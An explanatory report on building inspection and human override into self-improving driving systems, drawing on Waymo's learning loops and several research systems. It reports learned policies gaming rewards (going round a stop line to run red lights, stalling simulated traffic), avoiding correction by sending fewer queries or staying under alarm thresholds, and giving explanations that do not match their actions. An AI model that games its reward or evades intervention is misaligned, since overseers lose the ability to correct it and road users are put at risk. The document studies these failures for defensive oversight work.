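# Keeping Self-Improving Driving Systems Open to Inspection and Human Override

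## What a self-improving driving system is, and what oversight of it means

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, within stated conditions, while it is switched on. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel runs on one. For about two decades, engineers wrote most of the rules these systems followed. Developers now increasingly fit driving behavior to data instead, and some have automated much of that process. One model drives, another simulates traffic, and a third, called the critic, grades the result. The grades are used to change the driving model, and then the cycle repeats. This cycle is called a learning loop. A self-improving driving system is one in which an automated loop changes the system's policy, rules or memory, using its own driving or simulated driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes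 such a loop behind a commercial robotaxi service.

The loop reliably raises a score. Whether the driving also improves depends on how closely the score tracks good driving, and people outside the loop have to check that. Anyone who must build oversight for such a system, or judge whether that oversight is adequate, therefore needs to ask whether the system could come to make decisions through mechanisms that people cannot inspect or override, and which measures would help.

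Suppose a driverless car with one passenger in the back seat comes upon a school bus stopped on the other side of an undivided street, its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Passing such a bus is illegal in every US state, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, which tells drivers to wait until the lights stop, the arm folds back and the bus begins to move. The car stops, but a few seconds later it pulls away and passes the bus while children are still boarding. Something close to this happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal accident investigators at the NTSB. What made the car go, who could have changed that, and how fast?

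As a rough estimate, suppose the car stopped 15 metres short of the bus and pulls away at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. Distance is half the acceleration times the square of the time, so the car draws level with the bus after √15, or about 3.9, seconds, moving at roughly 17 miles an hour. Anyone trying to prevent the pass therefore has less than four seconds from when the wheels start to move, including the time the car needs to brake.

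### The driving task

The usual definition of the driving task comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which regulators and companies often cite. Published by the engineering standards body SAE International, it defines the task as the real-time work of driving: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination.

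Engineers have traditionally built driving systems as a chain of sensing, predicting, planning and acting. At the school bus, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects: a large stationary vehicle, an extended arm, red lamps and four small pedestrians on the kerb. Prediction software estimates where each will be over the next several seconds. The planner then picks a path and a speed, which here means stopping and waiting, and control software converts the plan into brake pressure.

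An error in any module can produce the same illegal pass. The perception module may have sampled the bus's lamps between flashes. The prediction module may have assigned a very low probability to the children stepping out, or the planner may have a rule for buses ahead in its own lane but none for oncoming ones. As long as each module passes a readable result to the next, an investigator can check the results in order and find the module that failed. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists easier debugging among the main advantages of this modular design, along with the freedom to replace one part without changing the rest.

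### Who is supposed to be driving

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving everywhere a typically skilled human could drive). The levels describe the roles a design assigns to the person and the system, not how well either performs them. The manufacturer sets the level, and nobody can determine it just by testing the vehicle. Three of the levels matter most for oversight.

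| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system cannot continue | What happens when the person asks for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, at all times | The driver | The system disengages at once |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | A person who must be ready to take over on request | The system disengages at once |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system, by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop | The system may delay disengaging |

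A Level 2 system is classed as driver assistance, not as an automated driving system, however much of the trip it steers. Using one can now be very different from what that label suggests. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a product class, informally called "L2++", in which the driver enters a destination and the car handles the entire route while the driver watches, ready to intervene instantly. The software may be closely related to a robotaxi's.

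At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must take over driving when the system requests it. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At 35 miles an hour, a car travels about 78 metres in five seconds. The system makes the request when it detects a fault in itself or the approach of a limit on the conditions it was built for. A policy that confidently misreads a school bus's stop arm detects neither, so the system makes no request, and the person has no particular reason to start watching the road again.

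The car in the example is at Level 4. When it cannot continue, it must, without anyone's help, reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The passenger can ask it to stop driving, but the design may delay the response. SAE International even allows a design that bars the passenger from taking over, for the reasonable purpose of avoiding crashes caused by a sudden handover. The passenger therefore has less power to intervene at the point where the system takes on the most. The remaining human control is mostly outside the car, usually through remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere sends the vehicle advice or instructions. Direct remote driving is a separate and stronger form of control.

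### From written rules to learned policies

Hand-written planners cannot cover every rare situation that traffic produces, a problem the field calls the long tail. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that engineers could spend years adding special cases for situations that human drivers handle by intuition. The alternative is a learned policy, a function that turns what the vehicle senses into a planned path or control command. Developers fit this function to data or experience instead of writing it by hand.

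There are two main ways to fit a driving policy. In imitation learning, the network receives recordings of human driving and adjusts itself until its output matches what the human did. This quickly produces natural, competent driving, but the policy also copies whatever is in the recordings. If enough of the recorded drivers rolled past stopped school buses, the policy will too. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the policy is driving for itself, a small deviation carries the car into situations that good drivers rarely got into, where the data is thin, and the errors compound.

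In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a critic or a formula scores the outcome. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers commonly apply it after imitation, to move the policy beyond human habits in rare and dangerous situations. The rewards Nebot and Berrio Perez list include wider safety margins, smoother speed changes and less need for intervention.

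An investigator can, at least in principle, look for the human examples behind behaviour learned by imitation. A manoeuvre learned by reinforcement may have no human precedent, and its origin lies in the reward and the simulator. If the reward deducts points for every second of waiting and the simulator rarely shows a school bus's stop arm, training will favour passing the stopped bus, even though no engineer wrote or approved that rule.

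Many recent systems use an end-to-end model, one network trained as a whole from sensor input to planned path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes models that map sensor input directly to an action from those that also receive supervision on what they perceive. Guan and colleagues point out that many systems called end-to-end still produce structured intermediate results, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects, and get the label because all their parts are trained together to produce the final plan. They also find a planned path much easier to check than a raw steering command, since software can compare the path with the drivable area and the positions of other road users before the car follows it. When a jointly trained network fails, however, finding the responsible part can be harder than in a modular chain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from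 Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the opacity of pure end-to-end designs as a reason for adding a separate layer that checks every proposed path.

A vision-language-action model takes in images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path or an action. The text is attractive for oversight because the car at the bus might produce the sentence "school bus with lights flashing, waiting" alongside its plan to wait. However, the sentence may be unrelated to the plan.

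### Inspectability

Inspectability is the degree to which people can find out why the system acts as it does and predict what it would do in other cases. Two standard terms cover parts of this. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, defines both in the glossary of *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). Explainability is a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand, and interpretability means that people can assign meanings to its elements. Inspectability also includes prediction, because a regulator who has a satisfying explanation of one pass still needs to know what the system would do when a bus is parked on a bend in the rain. The Forum asks authorities to guarantee a sufficient level of explainability, especially for self-learning tools. One good reason for this emphasis is that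 an explanation of one version may not hold for the next.

Inspection can fail in several ways. One is that the decision may be unreadable. The logs hold the camera images and the path the car took, but nobody can interpret the millions of numbers computed in between. An engineer can confirm that the car passed the bus, but not why. More readable intermediate results would help, as would tools for examining the network's internal activity.

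Or engineers may be able to explain the decision only afterwards. They replay the scene offline, erase first the stop arm and then the other cars from the images, and after a week establish that the policy set off because the vehicle beside it did. This finding can prevent many similar passes, but it comes too late to protect the children who were boarding that morning. Protecting people in the moment requires something that works without an explanation, such as a runtime monitor, which is a separate component that checks each planned action while the vehicle drives and can replace it.

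The most difficult case is a decision with a readable but false explanation. For example, the model writes "the bus's lights are off, proceeding" when its plan depended entirely on the movement of the neighbouring car. Guan and colleagues list this explanation-action mismatch among the known risks of language-based driving models. A faithful explanation reports what produced the action. One that is merely plausible can be worse than none, because it leads engineers to repair a lamp detector that played no part in the decision. A longer explanation doesn't solve this problem. To test an explanation, someone has to change the supposed cause and see whether the action changes.

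### Controllability

Controllability is the degree to which people can stop, redirect, correct or withdraw the system in time for it to matter. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, sets two conditions for it. The system must represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions. The first condition is a modest form of inspectability, so the two properties are related, but in practice a system can have one without much of the other. ISO/IEC calls controllability important at every level of automation, including for systems that cannot be fully explained. For example, a working stop button can stop a car that nobody understands, provided someone knows to press it.

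The simplest failure is the absence of any control. The passenger in the back seat has no pedal and perhaps no button, and the remote assistant can answer the car's queries but cannot command it to stay where it is. Designers can fix this by building the control and connecting it to something the learned policy cannot bypass.

In other cases the control exists, but people are too slow or too few to use it. Four seconds is little time for a remote assistant to notice an alert, understand an unfamiliar street and respond over a mobile network, perhaps while other cars are waiting. Better displays and more staff help up to a point. Beyond that, an automatic check has to make the decision, or the car has to stay still by default until a person confirms that it may go. Staying still does little harm at a school bus, where the car has already stopped in a safe place, but it would be a poor default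 on a railway crossing.

The remaining failure is specific to systems that learn, because training may have taught the system to avoid correction. A policy rewarded for a reduced need for intervention can earn that reward by driving better, but also by sending fewer queries to remote assistants or keeping its plans just inside the thresholds that set off an alarm. The policy needs no motive to do this, only a score that counts interventions as losses. ISO/IEC defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe one in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, and gives causes such as lost communication and security failures. Learned avoidance does not fit that definition well, because the link still works and the car would execute a stop command, but people have fewer occasions to send one.

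The right fix therefore depends on the failure. A faster link to the remote centre does not help if the policy no longer sends queries, nor does hiring more assistants if their console lacks the right command. Correcting learned avoidance requires changing the reward and the training data, and the people or programs that check for it must be ones the policy's behaviour cannot influence.

The question "Who could have changed it?" therefore has several answers for the car at the bus. A runtime monitor could have blocked the plan within a fraction of a second. A remote assistant might have changed it within a few seconds, if it had received a query and had a suitable command. The people who chose the reward and approved that version of the policy had weeks to act. They could also have had the largest effect, because every car running that version is liable to make the same mistake at the next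 bus.

### The order of the work

Oversight begins with an inventory of what the system changes in itself and who approves each change, because nobody can inspect or veto a change they do not know about. An assessor can then work out where the self-improvement loop might make a decision hard to see or gradually weaken a correction. The next step is inspection, which means choosing an architecture that keeps decisions readable, examining the inside of the trained network, and testing whether the reasons it gives actually drive its actions. Control has to cover whatever inspection cannot settle. It consists of overrides, first for a person in the vehicle and then for a vehicle with no driver, and a limit on the learned driver that learning cannot change. Approving a version, monitoring it on the road and, if necessary, withdrawing it come last, because there is not enough evidence for these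 decisions until the earlier steps are done.

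## List what the system changes in itself and who approves each change

Suppose a week after its car passed the school bus, the developer announces a fix. Engineers may have retrained the network, which shifts millions of numerical weights slightly. They may have added a rule about stop arms, edited the planner's code or raised the critic's penalty for passing a stopped bus. Or an automated loop may have found the event in the logs and produced the correction without any engineer's involvement. An assessor who wants to know whether the fix is sound, and what else it altered, first has to find out which of these happened.

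An inventory made beforehand makes that much easier. It lists every part of the system that can change in a way that affects driving, and the people who can stop each change.

### Making the inventory

The list should cover everything that could make the next version drive differently from the one now running on the cars. This includes the driving network's weights, written rules, stored records of earlier drives, the map, the program code around the network and its numerical thresholds. It also includes things that are not on the car, such as the training data, the simulator, the reward and the critic. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a loop in which every iteration uses driving failures to correct the training data as well as to update the model. A reviewer who compared only the old and new models would miss the corrections to the data.

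Each entry then needs answers to five questions:

- Does the change happen in a data centre, where people can test the result before any car receives it, or in the vehicle, where it may take effect at the next junction?
- How often does it happen?
- What record remains? A useful one holds the old version, the new version, the drives that prompted the change and the test results.
- Who can refuse the change before it takes effect?
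- Who can reverse it afterwards, and how long does that take across the whole fleet?

The answer to "who" should be a named role. If an automatic test can refuse a change, the inventory should include the person who chose the test and its pass mark. Refusing and reversing a change need separate answers, because a company may be able to block a release but have no copy of last month's critic to restore.

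Someone needs to check the list against the car itself. One easy way is to compute a digital fingerprint of every file on a test car, drive the car for a week and compute the fingerprints again. If a file's fingerprint has changed and the list has no entry for it, the list is incomplete. The team should also test that changes can be reversed by undoing one from the previous month.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example of an update that somebody needed to refuse. The experiment retrained three driving models on their own failures over several rounds. The early rounds were open-loop, meaning that the models proposed paths for recorded scenes, which could not react to them. One of the models, AutoVLA, then drove in closed loop, where its actions changed what happened next. Its pedestrian collision rate had risen from 0.356 before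 the retraining to 0.749, and its rate of safe passage had fallen from 0.595 to 0.227. A developer who looked only at the open-loop scores would have shipped the worse model. Further training in closed loop improved all three models' ability to complete the test scenarios.

*Physical AI* (2026) builds the refusal into the loop as an acceptance step. Let π(k) be the current policy and π′ the candidate. Both drive in closed loop on a held-out set of situations, collected under conditions that training never sees, and then:

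π(k+1) = π′ if π′ outperforms π(k), and π(k) otherwise.

This is a sensible default, but it compares the two policies only on what the held-out set contains. If the set has no school buses, a candidate that drives past them can still win. The inventory therefore needs a separate entry for the held-out set that names who may edit it.

### Waymo's two loops

Waymo has published a fairly detailed account of the learning loops behind its robotaxis. The three models it names, the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic, all begin as adaptations of one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. These adaptations, called teachers, are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller student models to reproduce what the teachers do. The cars run the student Driver, which needs its own line in the inventory because a finding about the teacher may not hold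 for the student.

The inner loop is reinforcement learning run entirely in simulation, with the Critic's assessment as the reward or penalty. Waymo adapted the generator that creates the simulated worlds, including camera images and lidar data, from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Engineers steer the generator with text prompts, by rearranging the road and the other traffic, or by changing the driving commands. Changing the commands lets them test whether the car could safely have driven more confidently where it yielded. This is useful when the car merges timidly, but dangerous at a school bus, because a simulated pass may well end without a collision and the Critic has to penalise it anyway.

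The outer loop begins with real driving and runs as follows:

1. The Critic searches the fleet's logs and flags poor driving. Feedback from riders and communities also points to problems.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour and trains the Driver on them.
3. The retrained Driver goes through the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked.
4. Waymo's safety framework has to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk. Only then does the new Driver go out to the cars.

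This loop can correct the pass in Austin only if the Critic flags it as an offence, the generated alternative keeps the car still until the stop arm folds back, and the Simulator shows a stop arm and children. A Critic that doesn't account for stop arms would miss the offence in the first step and approve a bad fix in the third. A complaint from outside would then be the most likely way for the offence to enter the loop.

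In Waymo's account, people are involved mainly at the release stage. According to Waymo, the Critic examines millions of road miles a week, which frees engineers for the most complex cases, and expert human judgement supplements the metrics in each deployment decision. This is reasonable for the Driver's weights, since a new version cannot reach a car without passing the release decision. Approval of the other changes is less clear. Neither post names anyone who approves a change to the Critic, although such a change alters what counts as poor driving in every later round. The common foundation model makes this more pressing, because one update to it could change the Driver, the Critic and the simulator together. An assessor should ask for a separate version number for each, and for at least one comparison in which the old Critic grades both the old Driver and the new one.

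Two smaller entries are easy to overlook. The separate onboard layer that checks the Driver's paths is also AI-based, so somebody must approve each version of it too. Waymo also describes an automated system that continuously updates its maps, which the car uses as a kind of memory. If map updates reach the cars between software releases, they change what the car expects on a street without going through the four steps above.

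### What other developers describe

NVIDIA publishes the parts of a learning loop for other companies to assemble. *AlpaGym* (2026), which is still in early development, runs a driving policy in a simulator, scores the drives and trains the policy on them. In NVIDIA's workflow, the developer defines the reward from the simulator's measurements, starts the training and exports checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). This workflow suits an inventory well because a reviewer can read the reward, compare it with last month's and restore an earlier checkpoint. The company using the tools decides whether to refuse an update.

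A carmaker that uses a supplier's tools also takes on the supplier's changes to them. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* proposes using the large Alpamayo 2 Super model to evaluate the smaller models that run in vehicles, and NVIDIA also offers a pipeline that labels training data automatically. If a carmaker adopts both, a new version of either may change the carmaker's own standard of good driving, so somebody at the carmaker should be able to decline it.

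The accounts of Tesla, Wayve and Rivian are second-hand and less detailed. Teslarati reports Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy as saying that the fleet supplies the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which automated pipelines pick the most valuable training samples. Autonomous Vehicle International describes Wayve's GAIA-3, a 15-billion-parameter model that generates driving scenes, including dangerous what-if cases for evaluation. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a loop at Rivian in which a recorder in customers' cars uploads events that seem important or interesting, and reinforcement learning later refines the driving model.

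The conditions that trigger an upload from Rivian's recorder belong on the list, though most people would leave them off. They determine what the loop can learn from. If a car passes a school bus smoothly, with no hard braking and no contact, it may trigger nothing, and the data centre never receives the drive. Whoever can edit those conditions has considerable influence over the next version.

### REINS: a memory of readable rules

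The loops described so far change the driving model in a data centre. In *REINS*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a planner that keeps changing while it drives. It adds rules to a memory and leaves the weights of its language model unchanged. Each rule links a set of measurable conditions to one of five actions: speed up, slow down, move left, move right or carry on. For example, one rule calls for a lane change when the gap in the target lane exceeds 30 metres and a collision there is more than five seconds away.

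The planner looks in this memory at every decision step, five times a second. When the memory has nothing suitable, a four-part cycle begins.

1. Miss. The search returns no rule, or the best match scores below a set threshold.
2. Propose. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the scene and writes a candidate rule using a fixed vocabulary of variables. Software sets the rule's numerical thresholds from recent driving.
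3. Verify. A learned model of traffic predicts the next five steps. The software accepts the rule only if all its conditions hold throughout.
4. Store. The accepted rule goes into a database. If the same rule is already there, the software averages the old and new confidence values.

When a proposal fails and no stored rule fits, the software raises a takeover alert and picks the action with the longest predicted time to collision. The full cycle takes about 1.6 seconds, far too long for a control decision, so the experiments paused the simulation while it ran. On a real car, Cui and colleagues would run the cycle in the background and use the new rule in later encounters.

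Cui and colleagues tested the planner on four simulated road layouts and two sets of German traffic recorded by drone, with 1,000 episodes of each. The planner called the language model at 68–79% of decision steps in the first 250 episodes, depending on the setting, and at 12–19% in the last 250. On the simulated highway, the collision rate by the end was 5.67% of episodes, compared with 9.63% for a planner whose memory was fixed at its original 88 rules. The traffic was deliberately difficult, and the planner received perfect information about its surroundings. Cui and colleagues state that these rates are not good enough for deployment.

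An assessor should like that the fixed vocabulary limits what a new rule can be about and that anyone can read the result. However, the approval step is weaker than it looks, because five steps at five per second predict only one second ahead. A car that pulls away from the school bus at 2 metres per second squared covers one metre in that time, so the prediction would end well before the car drew level with the children.

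The record is also less complete than it looks. On the highway, the language model made roughly 39,000 proposals, and the software accepted about 31,000 (80%). Only 57 were new rules. Nearly all the others matched rules already in the memory and changed their confidence values, which help determine how much weight the planner gives each rule when choosing an action. Each match averages the rule's current value with the proposed one, so after five matches the original value contributes only 1/32 of the result. A reviewer who compared the lists of rules from before and after would find the 57 additions but could miss thousands of changes to the confidence values of existing rules.

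No person approved any of these changes as they happened. Cui and colleagues later audited the 57 new rules and judged 54 consistent with driving guidelines. The other three were too specific ever to apply again. This is a good result, but a later audit cannot block a rule before it takes effect. The published cycle also has no step for deleting rules, so its memory can only grow.

### Are thousands of readable rules still inspectable?

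Across the six settings, REINS ended with 1,023 rules. At five minutes each, a person could read them all in about 85 hours. But reading them one by one would not be enough to predict what the car will do, because two or three rules typically apply at once and a learned network scores how relevant each one is. When Cui and colleagues switched off the step that selects rules by context, collisions rose by 22–43%, which they attribute to conflicting constraints. A thousand rules make about half a million pairs, which is too many for anyone to read.

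Software can narrow the search. The database links each rule to the variables it uses, so a reviewer can find every rule that recommends speeding up without checking for pedestrians, then test those rules in simulation. A few thousand rules probably remain inspectable in the sense that people can search them, test them and read the ones that mattered in a particular decision. But people lose their understanding of the whole set well before searching it becomes slow. With 100,000 artificial rules in the memory, a search still took less than a millisecond.

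It therefore makes sense to let the system add rules no faster than people can review them. The 57 highway rules came from under six hours of simulated driving, and reviewers would have the most work when a fleet enters unfamiliar territory. When Cui and colleagues moved a memory built from the German recordings to the simulated highway, the planner called the language model at 86% of steps in the first 250 episodes. A cap on new rules between reviews would make the system wait for its reviewers when its old rules fit worst.

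### EvoAD: a memory of scene features

*EvoAD* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the original driving model unchanged and adds a memory, but most of the memory is in a form people cannot read. For each scene, the original planner proposes 256 paths. A filter removes the clearly bad ones, a second network predicts how the scene would develop under each of the rest, and an evaluator picks one. After the system follows that path, it receives a score and stores the experience. On a later attempt, another network retrieves similar experiences and adjusts the path, concentrating on whatever scored badly before.

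The main test was NAVSIM v1, a benchmark that scores planned paths for safety, progress and comfort. The original planner scored 88.3. The full system scored 90.6 in its first round, 92.6 in its second and 93.4 in its fifth. Each round used the same test scenes, about 12,000 of them, and the benchmark's feedback from one round fed into the next. Of the total gain of 5.1 points, 2.3 came before any feedback and 2.8 came after the system had received scores on those same scenes.

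A real car never gets a second attempt at the same moment, but it does meet similar ones, so experience from other recordings is the more relevant test. As Yang and colleagues filled the memory with such experience, the second-round score rose to as much as 92.56. Some of the benefit evidently carries over to new scenes. For use on the road, they suggest taking the feedback from takeovers, jerky motion and lane deviations. A takeover would then stop the car and lower a score that shapes its later driving, so the inventory should list takeovers under both the reward and the overrides.

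Engineers can read only part of an EvoAD record. They can plot and compare the chosen path and its scores, but the descriptions of the scene and its predicted future are unlabeled numbers. Retrieval depends on the scene description, so an engineer could establish that the car moved further left because of an experience at another junction without being able to tell why the two junctions counted as similar. A REINS rule is easier to inspect in this respect because it specifies when it applies.

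Reversing a change is also a problem, because the memory keeps one record per scene and overwrites it whenever a new attempt scores better. The earlier record is lost unless the developer logs it separately. However, Yang and colleagues find that a developer can freeze the memory once it is rich enough. The developer could then test and release it in the same way as a new set of weights.

### Policies and tools written as code

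Code changes are the easiest to record because software teams have long had tools that show who changed which line. *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) combines code changes with retraining. Its inner loop retrains a router that sets how much computation each plan receives, an agent that selects driving skills, and a scheduler that controls when the agent thinks again. In its outer loop, GPT-6 reviews failed drives and identifies what was at fault, and a coding agent rewrites the skills or the software layer that runs them. The researchers review this code before the next round of driving, which is the clearest example of human approval in the four research systems.

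The example also shows why both loops belong in one inventory. The scheduler saves computation by skipping requests to reconsider. In a replay test, it kept 959 of the 1,002 requests that called for reconsideration and dropped the other 43. Some requests are mandatory and bypass the scheduler, so training cannot teach it to suppress them. But the coding agent may edit the software that issues those mandatory requests, so the protection depends on the reviewers of that code. An inventory of the inner loop alone would make the protection look permanent.

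In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes both the driving policies and the traffic situations meant to defeat them, all as Python programs. The newest policy tends to lose the ability to handle earlier situations, so the system keeps the older policies and draws one at random, with calculated probabilities, at the start of each episode. In a simulated town it had not encountered, this mixture succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the newest policy alone. The code is readable, but an investigator would also need to know which policy was driving at the time. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful precaution. Coding agents edit the policy, but a server chooses which version to keep, based on test cases the agents cannot see.

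### Frozen or continually changing

Of the systems described here in detail, only Waymo's drives passengers on public roads. Waymo says its Driver improves in the data centre and reaches the cars through a release decision. REINS, EvoAD, AgentMoT and COvolve have been tested only in simulators, on replayed recordings and on benchmarks. Their results show that a driving system can keep changing after deployment, but not that it can do so safely in traffic.

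Freezing the system between releases means that a mistake shared by the whole fleet lasts until the next release. In return, a test result stays valid for as long as that version is in use, and the developer can go back to an earlier version with known behaviour. Cars that learn individually might correct mistakes sooner, but two cars that were identical in the morning could behave differently by the evening, and an investigator would have to reconstruct what each one had in memory at the time of an incident.

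A workable compromise is to let cars collect experience and even propose rules, but to apply changes only after they have been tested and approved in the data centre. The delay is usually worth it. Developers may want an exception for urgent changes that only make the car more cautious, but someone still has to check those, because a more cautious car may stop where stopping is unsafe.

The table applies the inventory to the systems above. Where a developer's description leaves a question open, the entry lists what an assessor should ask for.

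| What changes | Where and when | Record | Who can refuse or reverse it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver weights, Waymo | Data centre, before each release | Flagged drives and simulation results; ask how long the company keeps them for each version | Safety framework and the people who make the deployment decision | Public roads |
| Critic, Simulator and shared foundation model, Waymo | Data centre; ask how often | Ask for separate version numbers | Ask for a named approver | Supports the public service |
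| Maps, Waymo | Continuous updates | Ask for the map version in each drive log | Ask for a named approver | Public roads |
| Reward and policy weights, NVIDIA | Developer's own computers, each training run | Reward definition and saved checkpoints | The company using the tools | Development tools |
| Rules and their confidence values, Cui and colleagues | While driving, when no stored rule fits | Readable rules; new confidence values replace old ones | Automatic one-second prediction; human audit only afterwards; no deletion step | Simulation and replay |
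| Stored paths, scores and scene features, Yang and colleagues | After a drive, when the score improves | One record per scene, overwritten | Automatic score comparison; a developer can freeze the memory | Benchmark |
| Skills and execution code, Huang and colleagues | Between rounds of driving | Code changes | The researchers, before the next round | Simulation |
| Weights of the router, agent and scheduler, Huang and colleagues | Between rounds of driving | Ask for a saved copy from each round | Ask for a named approver | Simulation |
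| Policy and traffic programs, Sygkounas and colleagues | Each iteration | Archive of earlier programs; ask for a log of which one drove | Automatic selection by score; older programs stay available | Simulation |

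## Check how self-improvement could hide a decision or resist correction

A complete inventory shows an assessor when the driving network changed and who approved the change, but not what the network learned. A learning loop keeps whatever raises the score, and the behaviour that raises it most may be one that nobody chose.

Shortcuts, badly specified rewards and simulator errors can produce such behaviour, and a critic with the same weaknesses as the driving policy can fail to detect it. Training on human interventions can also teach the policy to avoid correction.

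### Shortcuts that replace looking at the road

Suppose a human driver waits 30 seconds at a stopped school bus. At ten frames a second, the recording yields 300 training examples. A policy that repeats its previous action gets 299 of them right and misses only the moment when the driver sets off. It therefore scores almost as well in imitation learning as a policy that responds to the stop arm.

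This is causal confusion, in which the policy learns something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it. The two nearly always occur together in the recordings, so the mistake shows only when the policy drives and one occurs without the other. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists three shortcuts that researchers have found in learned planners: copying the expert's previous action, relying on the car's own motion, and depending on the next target point of the route. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes the result as driving by inertia and attributes it to a common design, in which the planner receives the car's speed and acceleration mixed in with the scene and can largely ignore the scene.

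Ordinary test scores may not reveal that a driving system is relying on memory instead of what its cameras see. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced a strong camera-based planner's view of the current scene with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. These features can show the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not the car in front or the colour of the traffic light. On the NAVSIM v1 benchmark, the planner scored 93.7 with its cameras, 91.1 with memories alone and 72.9 with neither.

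A planner that cannot see traffic avoids most collisions on this test because the car's initial motion often shows that the human driver had already begun to brake, and because the test lasts only four seconds. The memory-based planner also drove more cautiously where traffic is usually dense. Removing the cameras hurt performance much more on Bench2Drive, where routes are longer and the car's actions affect what happens next.

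The experiment shows that NAVSIM permits the shortcut, but not that planners with cameras take it. If a planner does take it, however, selecting new versions by such a score does little to remove it. EvoAD's gains on NAVSIM, for example, cannot by themselves establish that the system reacts better to other traffic.

An assessor can find a shortcut by changing one input and watching the plan. Blanking the cameras should ruin the score. A more specific test is to have the car approach the bus at a steady 25 miles an hour and check whether extending the stop arm changes the planned path. Another is to check whether the plan changes more when the tester alters the recorded speed than when the bus disappears. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) provides a similar probe for vision-language driving models and reports plans that followed information supplied as text. These tests belong in every round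 of the loop because new training data can bring a shortcut back.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes policies trained at the University of Tartu in a simulator where many copies of the same policy drive among one another. The policy earned 0.25 points for reaching each waypoint and lost up to 1 point for crossing the stop line at a red light. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to move into the oncoming lane, go round the end of the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty.

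Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations by one policy in CARLA, a different simulator. About 16% came from this loophole. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not. The proposed fix is an added penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

Training does not always find a loophole in the reward. Gigaflow, the earlier system the Tartu team was trying to reproduce, ran very few red lights, although as far as Sisask and colleagues know, it modelled the lights and the reward in much the same way. One clean training run is therefore poor evidence that a reward has no loopholes.

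*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from training environments that leave out a necessary constraint, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The Tartu case could fit either category, because someone could fix it by lengthening the stop line in the simulator or by attaching the penalty to the junction. In a company, different people may own the simulator and reward files, and each may reasonably think the other's file is at fault.

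Other reward failures are harder to notice. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a model for simulated traffic raised its speed score by making vehicles stall. The researchers discovered the problem when they checked whether the motion was plausible and found 76% of the vehicles stationary or nearly so. A measure that works well for evaluation can also be a poor reward for training. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a measure that compares a planned path with paths rated by people, but only at three and five seconds. A policy trained on it could score well at both times while straying in between, so the researchers added checkpoints at one, two and four seconds before using the measure for training.

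Some faults in a reward are visible before training begins. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes eight sanity checks, one of which is to work out how much risk the reward makes worthwhile. In the Tartu reward, the heaviest collision penalty at 10 metres per second is 2 points, the value of eight waypoints. Counting only those two terms, a manoeuvre that gains one extra waypoint is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is below 12.5%. The true tolerance is lower, because a serious collision also ends the drive and forfeits later rewards. Anyone approving a reward should do this calculation and decide whether they would defend the result in public.

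After training, the most useful warning is a score that rises while a related measure outside the reward stays flat or gets worse. At least one such measure should never be added to the reward. People should also watch a sample of the highest-scoring drives, because a policy that has found a loophole will probably score unusually well, and reviewers who watch only crashes would miss it.

### Errors in the simulator that favour the policy

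Even with a sound reward, a driving system can learn the wrong thing if the simulator predicts the wrong outcome. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested Vista and GEM, two networks that generate video of what will happen if a car follows a given path. The researchers took 100 real dashcam scenes that ended in a collision and started each prediction about half a second before impact. Vista predicted a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%.

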